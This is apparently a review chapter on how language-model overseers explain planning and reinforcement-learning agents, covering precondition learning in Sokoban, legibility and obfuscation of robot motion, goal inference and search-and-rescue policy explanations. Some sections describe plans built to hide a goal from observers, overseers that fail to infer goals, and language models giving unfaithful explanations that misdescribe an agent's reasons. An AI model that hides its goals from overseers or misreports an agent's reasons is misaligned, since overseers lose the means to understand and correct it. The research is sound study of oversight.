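"Why" and "how" questions were a weak point. When the researchers rephrased a question about how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes claimed that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. The mission's scientists don't use terms such as "reward function" and "value estimate", so the assistant's instructions forbid them, even though they name the quantities the planner uses to choose.

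Other researchers base the explanation on the search itself. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns the user's question into logical statements and checks them against the search tree. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a language model the recorded visit counts, value estimates and risks, and expands the tree if it doesn't contain enough evidence to answer the question. Using the search as evidence gets closer to what drove the choice, but the extra simulations happen after the choice was made. If an option starts to look bad only after those simulations, the planner can't have rejected it for that reason.

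### Learning the reasons from a simulator

In the work described so far, M_A was written in terms that people could read. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) deals with agents whose model people can't read, such as a neural network or a game's program code, as long as software can try out actions in it. Users list the concepts they think matter, and the software trains a classifier to recognise each one from examples. Users then propose an alternative to the agent's plan, and the software simulates it to see whether it fails or costs more.

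One test used a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing. A user might ask why the agent didn't push the box straight away.

1. The software lists the user's concepts that were absent when the push failed, say "switch on", "wall below" and "box beside target".
2. It makes random moves to reach other states near the two plans, and tries the push in each.
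3. Whenever the push works, it crosses out every listed concept that is absent from that state. A push that works with no wall below, for example, shows that pushing doesn't require a wall.
4. If "switch on" is the only concept left, the explanation is that the push failed because the switch was off.

If the list becomes empty, none of the user's concepts can be the missing precondition, and the software reports that the vocabulary is insufficient. For plans that work but cost too much, it looks for concepts that set a minimum cost for each step, such as "pushing from a pink cell costs at least 10". If even the full list can't account for the difference in cost, it also reports a gap in the vocabulary. A language model gives no comparable warning, because it can nearly always produce some reason.

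The warning can fail if one of the user's concepts happens to be true whenever the missing one is. Suppose the list lacks "switch on" but includes "player has left the first row", and the player has to leave the first row to reach the switch. Every successful push will then occur with the player out of the first row, so this concept will not be ruled out and will be wrongly given as the reason for a failure. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, warn of a similar mistake when software interprets people's demonstrations: it may settle on a hypothesis that uses familiar concepts when it needs a new concept. They suggest that the software should always remain somewhat uncertain.

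*Bridging the Gap* attaches a probability to each explanation. Let q be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and p the share of all sampled states in which it is present. After the software sees the action work in a state where the concept is present, the probability becomes

q′ = q / (q + p(1 − q))

If q starts at 0.5, one such observation raises it to 0.83 for a concept present in 20% of states, and a second raises it to 0.96. For a concept present in 95% of states, the first observation raises q only to 0.51, because the concept would probably have been there anyway. The full calculation also allows for classifier errors.

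In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the search found the right precondition for all four alternative plans. Its probability was only about 0.5 for three of them, which involved common concepts, and 0.86 for the fourth. In Sokoban, it exceeded 0.99. But the formula assumes that a concept irrelevant to an action is present no more often when the action works than in general. The concept "player has left the first row" breaks this assumption, and its probability would rise with every successful push. The experiments also treated concepts as independent, although Sreedharan and colleagues noticed that many of the concepts their participants listed were nearly the same.

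In one user study, 19 of 20 people preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only pointed out the failed action, which is evidence that such explanations are plausible. In a second study, people played the switch puzzle and got an explanation whenever they broke a rule. The 23 who were told the missing precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw the important parts of the image highlighted. The second study could have exposed a false explanation, because a player who believed in the wrong precondition would have kept failing.

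Even a correct precondition only describes the simulator. It explains the agent only if the agent reasons correctly with that simulator, as Sreedharan and colleagues assume. The CoinRun agent did not reason this way, since it ran past the coin to the end of the level even though the coin is worth 10 points in the game's code. Sreedharan and colleagues see a use for the method even in such cases, because people can use it to learn why one plan is better than another, however the agent chose.

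When the vocabulary is insufficient, the software can highlight the relevant part of the screen, ask the user for a word, and then test whether the new concept resolves the question. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) describes a system that needs less feedback to learn a new concept because it uses causal links to concepts it already has. The system is meant to let users state preferences, but explanations could use the same vocabulary. Sometimes people may have no suitable word, and the software would have to teach them one. Kambhampati and colleagues mention research on the concepts inside a chess network as a first step toward this.

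### Where the overseer's assumptions can still get in

The overseer can misread the question. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of their study's questions and found that the language model identified the type and the goal correctly in 91. Most of the errors were needless requests for clarification, which do little harm, or questions sent to the second language model when the solver should have answered them. The restatement in step 2 lets users catch some misreadings, but the software omits it for follow-up questions. The researchers switched off the part that translates new goals into the planner's language, so they couldn't detect a correct explanation of the wrong goal.

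The rover test shows why it isn't enough to check that each claim is supported. The full assistant made all the expected tool calls, with the right settings, for only 46.8% of questions. Some of its other calls or settings may have worked just as well. But if an assistant was asked about adding one drill site and reported accurate figures for another, all its claims would still count as supported.

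A wrong guess at M_H is harder to detect. A person who asks why the robot can't grasp the cup may already know that it hasn't seen the cup, and want to know why the camera missed it. Besch and colleagues compared the system's answers with answers they had written themselves, and had no users whose beliefs they could check. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving the person and the robot different true facts, letting them talk, and counting the changes needed to turn the person's final model into the combined set of facts. Because the researchers would know what each side started with, they could tell whether the robot filled the right gaps.

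The overseer also chooses what to mention. If dinner clashes with both the match and a piano lesson, "Dinner clashes with the match" is true, but a parent who cancels the match will still be unable to schedule dinner. Counting supported claims would not reveal the omission. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the user's attention and understanding, then picks the tone, format and level of detail that the user is most likely to accept. The system treats the planner as a black box, and 32 people gave their views of its explanations in a user study. A study like that could favour an explanation that omits the real reason if readers like it.

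Wording is the last point at which a language model's own view of the task can enter an explanation, and software can prevent this by using templates. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* describes a robot that runs memory exercises and ends one early. The software searches a causal model built from the robot's behaviour tree and finds that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or below the robot would have repeated the sequence. A template can express this without a language model. Evidence is mixed on whether readers mind the plainer wording. In the family-planning study, the group with language models rated its explanations as more helpful than the template group rated its own. But *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* cites a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of behaviour trees less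 understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones.

The frustration example also suggests a direct test of wording, which is to lower the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5. The robot will still end the exercise at 0.8, so its behaviour and the user's question stay the same. The number in a faithful explanation has to change, while an explanation with no number, such as "The user was getting frustrated", can stay as it is. The tests of the family planner, the wheelchair robot and the rover assistant did not include such a check.

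## What an observer can infer from a robot's actions

An overseer that can't consult the agent's planner or simulator has to work from behaviour alone. Roboticists have studied this problem because they wanted robots to move in ways that people nearby would understand, so they had to model mathematically how a person guesses a movement's purpose from watching it. The same mathematics applies to a language model that reads a log, and it distinguishes explanations that depend on what the robot did from those that only repeat what the overseer already believed.

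In an invented example, a robot starts at the south end of a 3×3 room and has to fetch something from shelf A or shelf B. It moves one cell at a time and never diagonally, so both shelves are three steps away.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (north) | shelf B | | shelf A |
| Row 2 | | | |
| Row 3 (south) | | start | |

### Expected, predictable, legible and obscure behaviour

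*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) uses labels to define *explicability*, which is how well a robot's behaviour matches an observer's expectations. Each action is labelled with the tasks it seems to serve, which may be several or none, and a domain-specific formula turns the labels into a score from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot tucks in its arm, picks up a parcel and drives off. An observer who doesn't see why it tucked in its arm will label only the other two actions. If the score is the share of actions with a label, this plan gets 0.67.

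Sreedharan and colleagues compare whole plans instead. The score falls as the distance D between the robot's plan π and the nearest expected plan grows, so in its simplest form it is

E(π) = −min D(π, π′), over every plan π′ that the observer expects

If D is the difference in cost, the robot that went round the boxes scored 5 − 7 = −2. In the 3×3 room, an observer who knows that the robot is fetching from B expects one of the three shortest routes, all of which score 0.

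*Predictability* is how well the observer can anticipate the rest of a plan. Sreedharan and colleagues score the start of a plan higher when the observer thinks the robot has fewer ways to finish it, given the goal. If the goal is B and the robot steps west, only one shortest route remains, which is to go north twice. If it steps north instead, two remain. Both steps are perfectly explicable, but the step west is more predictable. Researchers who study robot motion instead call a movement predictable if it matches what people expect from a robot with a known goal, which is close to explicability.

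Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa found in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) that *legibility*, or how quickly behaviour reveals the agent's goal, can conflict with predictability of motion. In an example from Dragan and Srinivasa's *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014), a robot hand reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. People expect it to reach straight for its target, but for much of a straight reach they can't tell which object it is after. If the hand first swings out, away from the wrong object, its path is less expected but reveals the target sooner. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting, since people write neatly for others but fall back on habit in their diaries. Their user studies also showed a limit to this exaggeration, as very unexpected movements confused people about what the robot was doing.

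*Obfuscation* is the opposite of legibility. A plan is *k-ambiguous* if it fits at least k goals, of which one is real and the rest are decoys. After a robot goes north twice in the 3×3 room, it could still be heading for either shelf, so its plan so far is 2-ambiguous. Robots may need to inform some observers and not others, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers planning legible or illegible motion for several observers. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe plans that hide a goal from an adversary who can run the planning algorithm on other inputs. An overseer who could run the algorithm this way could therefore still fail to identify the goal.

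A robot's behaviour can be hard to interpret even when the robot isn't hiding anything. A planner that chooses at random among equally short routes will often go north first, and the log will be the same as if it had gone north to mislead an observer.

### Working back from a path to a goal

To measure legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa needed a model of how an observer infers a goal from part of a path. They assume that people expect a robot to act efficiently, and that the probability of a path shrinks exponentially with its cost. The probability of the observed path, given goal G, is then the share of all routes to G that begin with it, with cheaper routes counting for more. Bayes' rule combines this with how likely the observer thought G was to begin with. If we simplify by keeping only the cheapest route in each case, the result is

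P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · e^(−W(G))

W(G) = cost of the path so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G

W(G) is the cost that the robot will have wasted if G is its goal.

Suppose the observer thinks each step carries a penalty of 1.5 for the robot. A step north wastes nothing, whichever shelf is the goal. A step west wastes nothing if the goal is B, but if the goal is A, the robot will have to come back, wasting two steps for a total penalty of 3. Since e³ is about 20, the step west is about 20 times more likely if the goal is B.

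The legibility of a whole path is an average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G*, with more weight on early moments. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) writes it as an integral. For separate steps it becomes

legibility = Σ f(t) · P(G* | path up to step t) / Σ f(t)

Let the weights f(t) be 3, 2 and 1 for the three steps, and let the observer start with no preference between the shelves. If the robot goes to B by stepping west and then north twice, the observer gives B a probability of 0.95 after every step, and the legibility is 0.95. If it takes an equally long route, north twice and then west, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95, and the legibility is 0.58.

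The costs and the initial probabilities P(G) in this calculation are the observer's. The robot's own costs and goal affect its path but don't appear in the formula. For an arm reaching across a table, it may be safe to assume that people expect something close to a straight line. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that tasks such as search and delivery have no such default, so the robot has to learn what its observers expect. Dragan and Srinivasa list finding the costs each observer has in mind as an open problem. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes earlier methods in which the planner and observer map the same observations into their own, different task spaces.

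The observer's inference can depend as much on the penalty it assumes for each step as on the robot's movement. If the observer assumes a penalty of only 0.25 per step, a robot whose goal is A loses just 0.5 by going west. The step west is then only 1.6 times as likely if the goal is B as if it is A, because the observer expects the robot to take inefficient steps fairly often.

### When the explanation is the overseer's prior

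Suppose the observer is now a language model whose prompt includes a note that shelf A holds the bestsellers, so it initially assigns a 90% probability, its *prior*, to the robot going to A. The table compares this model with an observer that initially considers each shelf equally likely. The penalty per step is 1.5, as before.

| Moves so far | P(B), starting from 50% | P(B), starting from 10% |
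|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| North | 50% | 10% |
| North, north | 50% | 10% |
| North, north, west | 95% | 69% |

After the robot takes two steps north, the language model still assigns a 90% probability to A. If someone asks why the robot went north, the model will answer, "To collect a bestseller from shelf A." It would give the same answer about a robot that was on its way to B, so by the replacement test the mention of shelf A is projection and is not based on the log.

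The step west multiplies the weight of B by 20, so B has 0.1 × 20 = 2 against 0.9 for A, which gives B a probability of 2/2.9, or 69%. The language model should now say that the robot is going to B. A second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise B to 98%. But if the language model regarded the robot as careless, as in the example with a step cost of 0.25, the step west would raise B only from 10% to 15%, and its explanation would still be about bestsellers.

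If nine out of ten trips go to shelf A, a language model that relies on this prior will be right about nine times out of ten when the path is ambiguous. But its answer will be based on warehouse trips in general, and the reader will take it for something observed about this robot. An overseer could avoid this by saying that the robot might be going to either shelf and that most trips go to A.

Illegible behaviour doesn't change the overseer's prior, but explicable behaviour can strengthen it. So far, the observer has had a fixed list of possible goals, whose probabilities add up to 100% even if the real goal isn't on the list. If the robot were heading for an unlisted charger in the middle of row 1, it would also go north twice, and the language model would still assign 90% probability to A. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an observer who also considers that none of its models may be right,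 in which case the robot could do almost anything.

Suppose the overseer is 95% confident in its own account of the robot and assigns the other 5% to "none of my accounts", under which the three moves available at the start are equally likely. If the robot makes a move to which the overseer's account gave a probability of 90%, confidence in the account rises to 98%. If the account gave the move only 1%, confidence falls to 36%, so one surprising move is enough to make the overseer doubt its account.

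The rise to 98% is also misleading, because it shows only that the account predicts the robot's step better than assuming it moves at random. Many other accounts could have predicted the same step. In training, for example, anyone who thought the CoinRun agents wanted the coin could have fully explained their behavior.

Robots that plan to be explicable make the problem worse. Such a robot looks for a plan close to what its observer expects, so two robots with different goals or cost functions will tend to behave more alike when the same person is watching. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the robot still has to use its own model, because the plan people expect may be impossible for it or far too inefficient. An overseer can learn most when such a robot departs from expectations. A strong prior is also most misleading in those cases, which fits what happened with the search-and-rescue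 agents in the next section.

### Whether language models use the evidence

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models revise their predictions about an agent's goal as they see more of its actions. Each problem gave the model a planner's file with the goal left out, a list of candidate goals (14 on average) and some of the actions from the agent's plan. The model had to assign each goal a probability, name the most probable goal or goals, and then explain its reasoning. A model that relied entirely on its prior would do equally well however many actions it saw.

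For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional program based on *landmarks*, which are actions that an agent must take to reach a given goal. The program calculates the share of each goal's landmarks that has already appeared. The table shows how often the true goal was among the goals named.

| Share of the plan's actions shown | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
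| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |

GPT-4o did no better with the complete plan than with a tenth of it. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, improved only after it had seen more than half of the actions. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, did almost as well as the landmark program.

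GPT-4o used the evidence more than its flat accuracy line suggests. A model could score by naming several goals at once, and GPT-4o named about four on average when it saw 10% of the actions but fewer than two when it saw them all. Its accuracy would have fallen if it had shortened its list without using the extra actions. The easiest domain had only two candidate goals, and GPT-4o nearly always named both when it saw 10% of the actions, so its perfect score there is little evidence that it could infer the goal.

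It is also unclear what prior GPT-4o had. Gusmão and colleagues attribute its early guesses to knowledge of the world, but more than half of the problems concerned stacks of lettered blocks, and general knowledge gives little reason to expect block P on block A. The researchers also noticed that GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal on the list. Like world knowledge, that preference doesn't come from the agent, but a better description of the warehouse or the blocks would not remove it. For further work, the researchers suggest shuffling the goals and disguising the names, which would help to separate the two causes.

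The difference between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 may be partly due to how much text they generated for each problem. GPT-OSS-20B generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of words), while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200. Tracking blocks through a long plan takes many small steps, and GPT-5.4 once inferred an entirely wrong stack of ten blocks even though it was given every action.

The written explanations were less reliable than the probabilities. GPT-4o justified one choice by saying that none of the candidate goals mentioned a certain block, when several did. In another case it gave the top score to a wrong goal because of blocks M and O, which had appeared neither in the observed actions nor earlier in its reasoning. These explanations were unfaithful because they misdescribed the agent's goal and didn't match the scores GPT-4o had just given. The prompt asked for the scores before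 the reasons, and Gusmão and colleagues did not test whether reversing the order would help.

### Why even complete behaviour may not settle the goal

Even an overseer that updated correctly and watched the robot in every possible room would have to assume something about how the robot plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planning method p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

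For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planning method that produces π from that reward. One such method ignores the reward and always produces π. For example, if a robot goes to shelf B wherever anyone puts it, at least four explanations fit everything it does.

- It wants to reach B and plans well.
- It wants to stay away from B and always picks the worst possible plan.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed set of moves.
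- It values each of those moves for its own sake and looks only one step ahead.

Moving the shelf will not show which of these accounts is right, because each can reproduce the robot's whole policy, including what it does after the shelf moves. In the earlier example, changing the room did distinguish the boxes from the toll, but only if we assume that the robot takes the cheapest route.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't help an observer pick out the sensible one. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) can get the policy by applying p to R, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the policy. The account in which the robot follows a fixed set of moves contains little more than the policy, so it is close to this lower limit. The account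 in which the robot wants to avoid B and plans as badly as possible differs from the sensible account only by two minus signs, so it is about as simple. The sensible account, with a realistic mixture of skill and error, is likely to be more complex than the degenerate ones. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol.

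The formula for legibility avoids the problem because it relies on the assumption that the robot plans reasonably well, which is why it makes wasteful paths exponentially less likely. An observer who assumed instead that the robot prefers waste would take the same step west as evidence for A and become more than 99% sure of it.

All four accounts predict the same behaviour, so they are equally good if a claim about a network's goal is only a summary of how it would act. The differences matter to someone who wants to act on the goal, for example by helping the robot or building a better one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the wrong reward function can then have extremely bad results.

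They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is acting irrationally. A language model may well have picked up the same ones from human writing. An engineer can check in a conventional planner's code that it searches for efficient plans, but this is harder to check in a trained network, and assumptions that work for people may not suit the network.

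### Language models as stand-ins for a human observer

The overseer also has to guess what its reader expects. Before acting, a robot could likewise ask a language model whether a person would find its plan strange. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo in this role in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of five settings and four kinds of behaviour (explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory). One of the situations is nearly the same as the 4×4 room with the boxes. For each situation, the language model answered a yes-or-no question such as "Would you find such a plan explicable?" and then chose a reason from a list.

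The researchers also asked 100 people about the situations, 20 for each setting. The participants agreed with the researchers' answers to the yes/no questions 69% to 74% of the time, depending on the setting. GPT-4 also did well, and in a statistical comparison its results were closer to the participants' answers than to the researchers'. People generally agreed with its written reasons, rating them 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5 on average for the four kinds of behaviour.

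Verma and colleagues then added a sentence to each situation saying that the human observer could not see the robot, and offered "Can't say" as a third answer. This answer was always correct, because an observer who can't see the robot can't judge its movements. GPT-4 chose it in only one of 20 cases. It kept answering from the plan in its prompt, which the observer had not seen. An irrelevant remark about a label on the robot also lowered its scores. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, GPT-4 switched between yes and no, although the version they highlight used the highest randomness setting, where some switching is expected.

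To check that people could handle the task, the researchers showed 20 new participants a video of a real Fetch robot picking up a block and stepping to the left, and 90% said that its goal was clear. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% chose "Can't say" and the rest chose "No". The researchers also gave the video frames to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, at four sampling rates. At three of these rates, it reported that it could not see the robot but still judged the plan legible.

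The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The blurred video covered only one of the 20 situations, and the main group of participants never saw the added sentence. The prompts also gave the language model the role of observer and then described the plan, so it could have interpreted the question as being about the plan as described.

The answer key is also a problem because it reflects the researchers' own guess at what an observer would expect, and that guess was often wrong. In the Fetch example, where the robot tucks in its arm before driving, the researchers counted "not explicable" as correct, but 70% of participants said they would find the plan explicable. Most participants also disagreed with the key on explicability in the search-and-rescue and package delivery settings. A language model that agreed with the key on these questions would have disagreed with most participants.

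Newer models do much better than GPT-4 on tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave several models stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered every time that the owner would look in the old place. The researchers then wrote 14 new variations to catch models that had only learned the usual story. Claude got full marks on 10 of them, and did worse when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

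Nearly every model failed the other four variations. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the top of the chest is in plain view, so Adu would see at once that the flower was gone. This is the opposite of GPT-4's mistake, which was to ignore that a person couldn't see something. Claude's answer also resembles the warehouse explanation, because it gives the usual ending to a familiar kind of story without using the detail that changes it.

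Another experiment, reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested models for the *curse of knowledge*, the tendency to let what one knows affect one's guess about what somebody else believes. An overseer that has read the robot's map could easily make this mistake about a reader who hasn't. The models had to give the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. Over 1,350 trials across five models and settings, GPT-5 was almost perfect and showed no such bias. GPT-4o-mini spread its probabilities over the containers, as if the question had been where the object might be.

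Some evidence from inside language models suggests that they can distinguish the two points of view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2024) on two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Simple classifiers could read both the character's belief and the actual situation from the models' internal activity, and changing that activity along the directions the classifiers had identified changed the models' answers. The same overview warns that even the best models are sensitive to small changes in test format, and that a model that correctly predicts what someone believes does not always act accordingly.

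*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would leave other characters with particular beliefs, true or false, without talking them into it. This is much like planning legible or misleading behaviour. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and beat the human participants, though changes of context affected it more than them. For some models, but not GPT-5, wrong answers to questions about a situation predicted failure when they had to act in it. A strong model's answers to questions about beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will tailor an explanation to its reader.

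Most of these tests use short stories about people and hidden objects, so they don't show how a current model would do on Verma and colleagues' robots. Judging how a robot seems to a person may also be harder than tracking what each person knows. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), language models rated interactions between people and robots, and their ratings were valid for engagement but not for strangeness. A robot would need to judge strangeness to predict whether its plan will puzzle the person watching.

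## Search-and-rescue agents that do not act as the overseer expects

The most direct evidence that a language model attributes its own understanding of a task to another program comes from a simulated rescue. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) put two agents, a medic and an engineer, in a grid of 20 rooms. Both can move to a neighbouring room, the engineer can clear rubble, and the medic can rescue victims, some of whom are hidden under rubble. Each agent sees only the room it is in, but the two remember and share what they find.

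The researchers wrote three kinds of policy by hand.

- *Search* agents explore every room before they clear any rubble or rescue anyone.
- *Rescue* agents clear rubble and rescue victims as they find them.
- *Fixed* agents ignore rubble, victims and unexplored rooms, and follow a set route.

The researchers wrote the policies themselves, so they knew M_A and could mark each explanation as true or false of the agent. They gave GPT-4 a description of the building and of what each agent can do, along with three worked examples, and asked it why an agent had made a particular move. In one condition, GPT-4 was given only the current state and the move. In another, it was also given records of what the same agent had done in other states. In the last, it was given a path through a decision tree that imitated the agent, instead of the full state.

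### From a policy to a path

A decision tree picks an action by running a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. Zhang and colleagues build one as a *surrogate*, a readable stand-in for a policy that people may not be able to read.

1. The software runs the agent and records each state along with the agent's action.
2. It fits a tree that picks the same action as the agent in as many of those states as possible.
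3. It lets the tree control the medic or engineer. The tree makes mistakes and ends up in states that the agent seldom reaches, so the software finds out what the agent would do there, adds those answers to the data and fits the tree again. It repeats this step several times.
4. To explain a move, it follows the tree from the top down to the chosen action and lists every test on the way, with its result. This list is the path.
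5. A template turns the path into English, with lines such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble", and the software puts it in GPT-4's prompt.

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as needing only observed states and actions. But step 3 also requires a way to find out what the agent would do in new states, so a log of its past behavior would not be enough.

A path can help because it can differ between two agents that make the same move in the same state. If an engineer has rubble two rooms to the east and an unexplored room beyond it, a Search engineer and a Rescue engineer would both go east. But a tree fitted to the Search engineer could reach "go east" by testing whether the far room is unexplored, without testing for rubble, while a tree fitted to the Rescue engineer would test for rubble. Real paths are harder to read. One in the published prompt has 32 lines, and 29 of them state what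 a room doesn't contain or where an agent isn't.

### Moves that fit either strategy

The researchers sampled *ambiguous* states like this one, in which searching and rescuing lead to the same move now but different moves on the next turn. A domain expert graded 20 explanations for each combination of agent and input. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the strategy correctly, along with its results for Fixed agents.

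| What GPT-4 had | Rescue agents, ambiguous states | Search agents, ambiguous states | Fixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and move only | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Records as well | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Tree path | 90% | 90% | 80% |

An ambiguous state and the agent's move aren't enough to tell a Search agent from a Rescue agent, so the first row shows GPT-4's default assumption, which was Rescue. That is a sensible guess for a game that the prompt introduces as "search and rescue".

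The result with records is harder to excuse. Records of a Search engineer can show it walking past rubble, yet GPT-4 didn't name the right strategy once in 20 attempts. A true success rate as high as 17% would occasionally produce 20 failures in a row, but a rate of 90% almost never would. GPT-4 also kept writing about rescue after a Search agent replaced a Rescue agent, even when it was given the new agent's records. By the replacement test, that content is projection. An observer who updated on evidence by Bayes' rule would have dropped the rescue assumption after seeing the agent ignore enough rubble.

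The input format may have made the result more extreme. The tree path was in English, while the other inputs described each room with five binary digits, because describing 20 rooms in English took up too much of the prompt. GPT-4 may have read the digits badly, but that doesn't explain why its mistakes leaned towards Rescue, since it named the Rescue strategy correctly from the same kind of digits.

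The worked examples may also have encouraged the assumption. A domain expert wrote their explanations without knowing which policy had produced the moves. In the published example for a Search engineer, three rooms in the north-west corner are unexplored and a nearby room contains rubble. The engineer goes north, which brings it closer to both the unexplored rooms and the rubble. The expert wrote that it was probably "moving towards the closest rubble", which seems wrong for an agent that explores every room first. The expert thus made the same assumption as GPT-4, and GPT-4 received that explanation as an example to follow. However, the published Search example for the tree condition also mentions rubble, and GPT-4 still reached 90% in that condition.

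### Right about the next move, wrong about the reason

A Fixed agent's moves have nothing to do with rescue, but GPT-4 almost always explained them as rescue unless it had the tree path. In a follow-up prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next move. Its predictions were right 65% of the time with records and 40% of the time with the tree path. From the records, it had identified that the agent moves north and south, and it could infer that an agent in the northernmost row has to turn back. It never gave a correct reason for the next move.

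The records would therefore have ranked above the tree path on a measure of simulatability for Fixed agents, even though they led to a correct account of the strategy in 5% of cases, compared with 80% for the tree path. The comparison isn't a pure test of the explanations, because GPT-4 used the records themselves to make its predictions. But it does show that an overseer can learn what an agent will do and still be wrong about why.

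With the tree path, GPT-4 named the strategy of Search agents in ambiguous states in 90% of cases, but the exact room the agent was heading for in only 35% (7 of 20). A reader could correctly learn that the engineer is exploring but expect it in the wrong room. When a Rescue agent was one step from its goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted its move after reaching the goal only 40% of the time, compared with 75% when given records and 65% when given only the state. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how local a path is. If the engineer is about to clear the rubble in its room, the path needs to contain little more than a test for that rubble, which doesn't indicate where the engineer will go afterwards. They suggest adding the current state to the prompt.

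The researchers also tried two other environments and three more language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling). GPT-4o ranked the explanations against facts taken from the policies. Tree-based explanations usually came first, but for GPT-4's explanations of a Pac-Man agent, the version with no behaviour data came first for correctness 40% of the time and the tree version 32%. Perhaps the Pac-Man agent mostly did what anyone would expect, so an overseer's assumptions would have worked about as well as evidence.

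### An explanation of the tree

The prompt to GPT-4 described the features in the path as "directly related to why the agent chose its action". Strictly, they are the features that led the *tree* to the action. Whether they also explain the agent's choice depends on how well, and in what way, the tree imitates the agent.

Over 5,000 test episodes, the trees chose the same action as the Search engineer 83% of the time and the Rescue engineer 96% of the time. The medics' trees matched 87% and 88% of the time, and the trees for Fixed agents always matched. The rates were 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent must reach a red ball. Errors matter more when an explanation covers a whole plan. If the Search engineer's tree made its errors independently, it would match ten moves in a row about 15% of the time.

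To avoid explaining a move the tree got wrong, the system writes an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. This leaves about one in six of the Search engineer's moves unexplained. The check is also least useful in ambiguous states. Suppose part of the Search engineer's tree tests for rubble by mistake. In an ambiguous state, the rubble and the unexplored rooms call for the same move, so the tree and the engineer agree and the system writes a false explanation. The 90% score suggests that this didn't happen often, but the researchers could measure that score only because they had written the policies themselves. With a trained network, they could have checked little besides whether the actions agreed.

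The Fixed agents help to separate the tree's errors from the language model's, because the trees copied these agents perfectly. GPT-4 still misnamed the strategy a fifth of the time and gave the correct reason for the next move only a quarter of the time.

A decision tree that matches every action of a neural network may still not show which features the network relies on. The fitting procedure selects tests that separate the agent's actions, whether or not the agent uses the features tested. For example, a tree fitted to the CoinRun agent in its training levels could test "Is the coin to the right?" and match the agent's actions even if the agent was only going right. A language model given this tree would write about the coin and could cite a path in the tree as support.

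The designers also decide which tests are possible. The Pac-Man tree can use walls, nearby ghosts, the direction of the closest food, and whether the ghosts are frightened. If a network responded to something else, the tree would approximate the network's behavior using only those four kinds of feature. Unlike the Sokoban software described earlier, it would not indicate that its vocabulary was insufficient.

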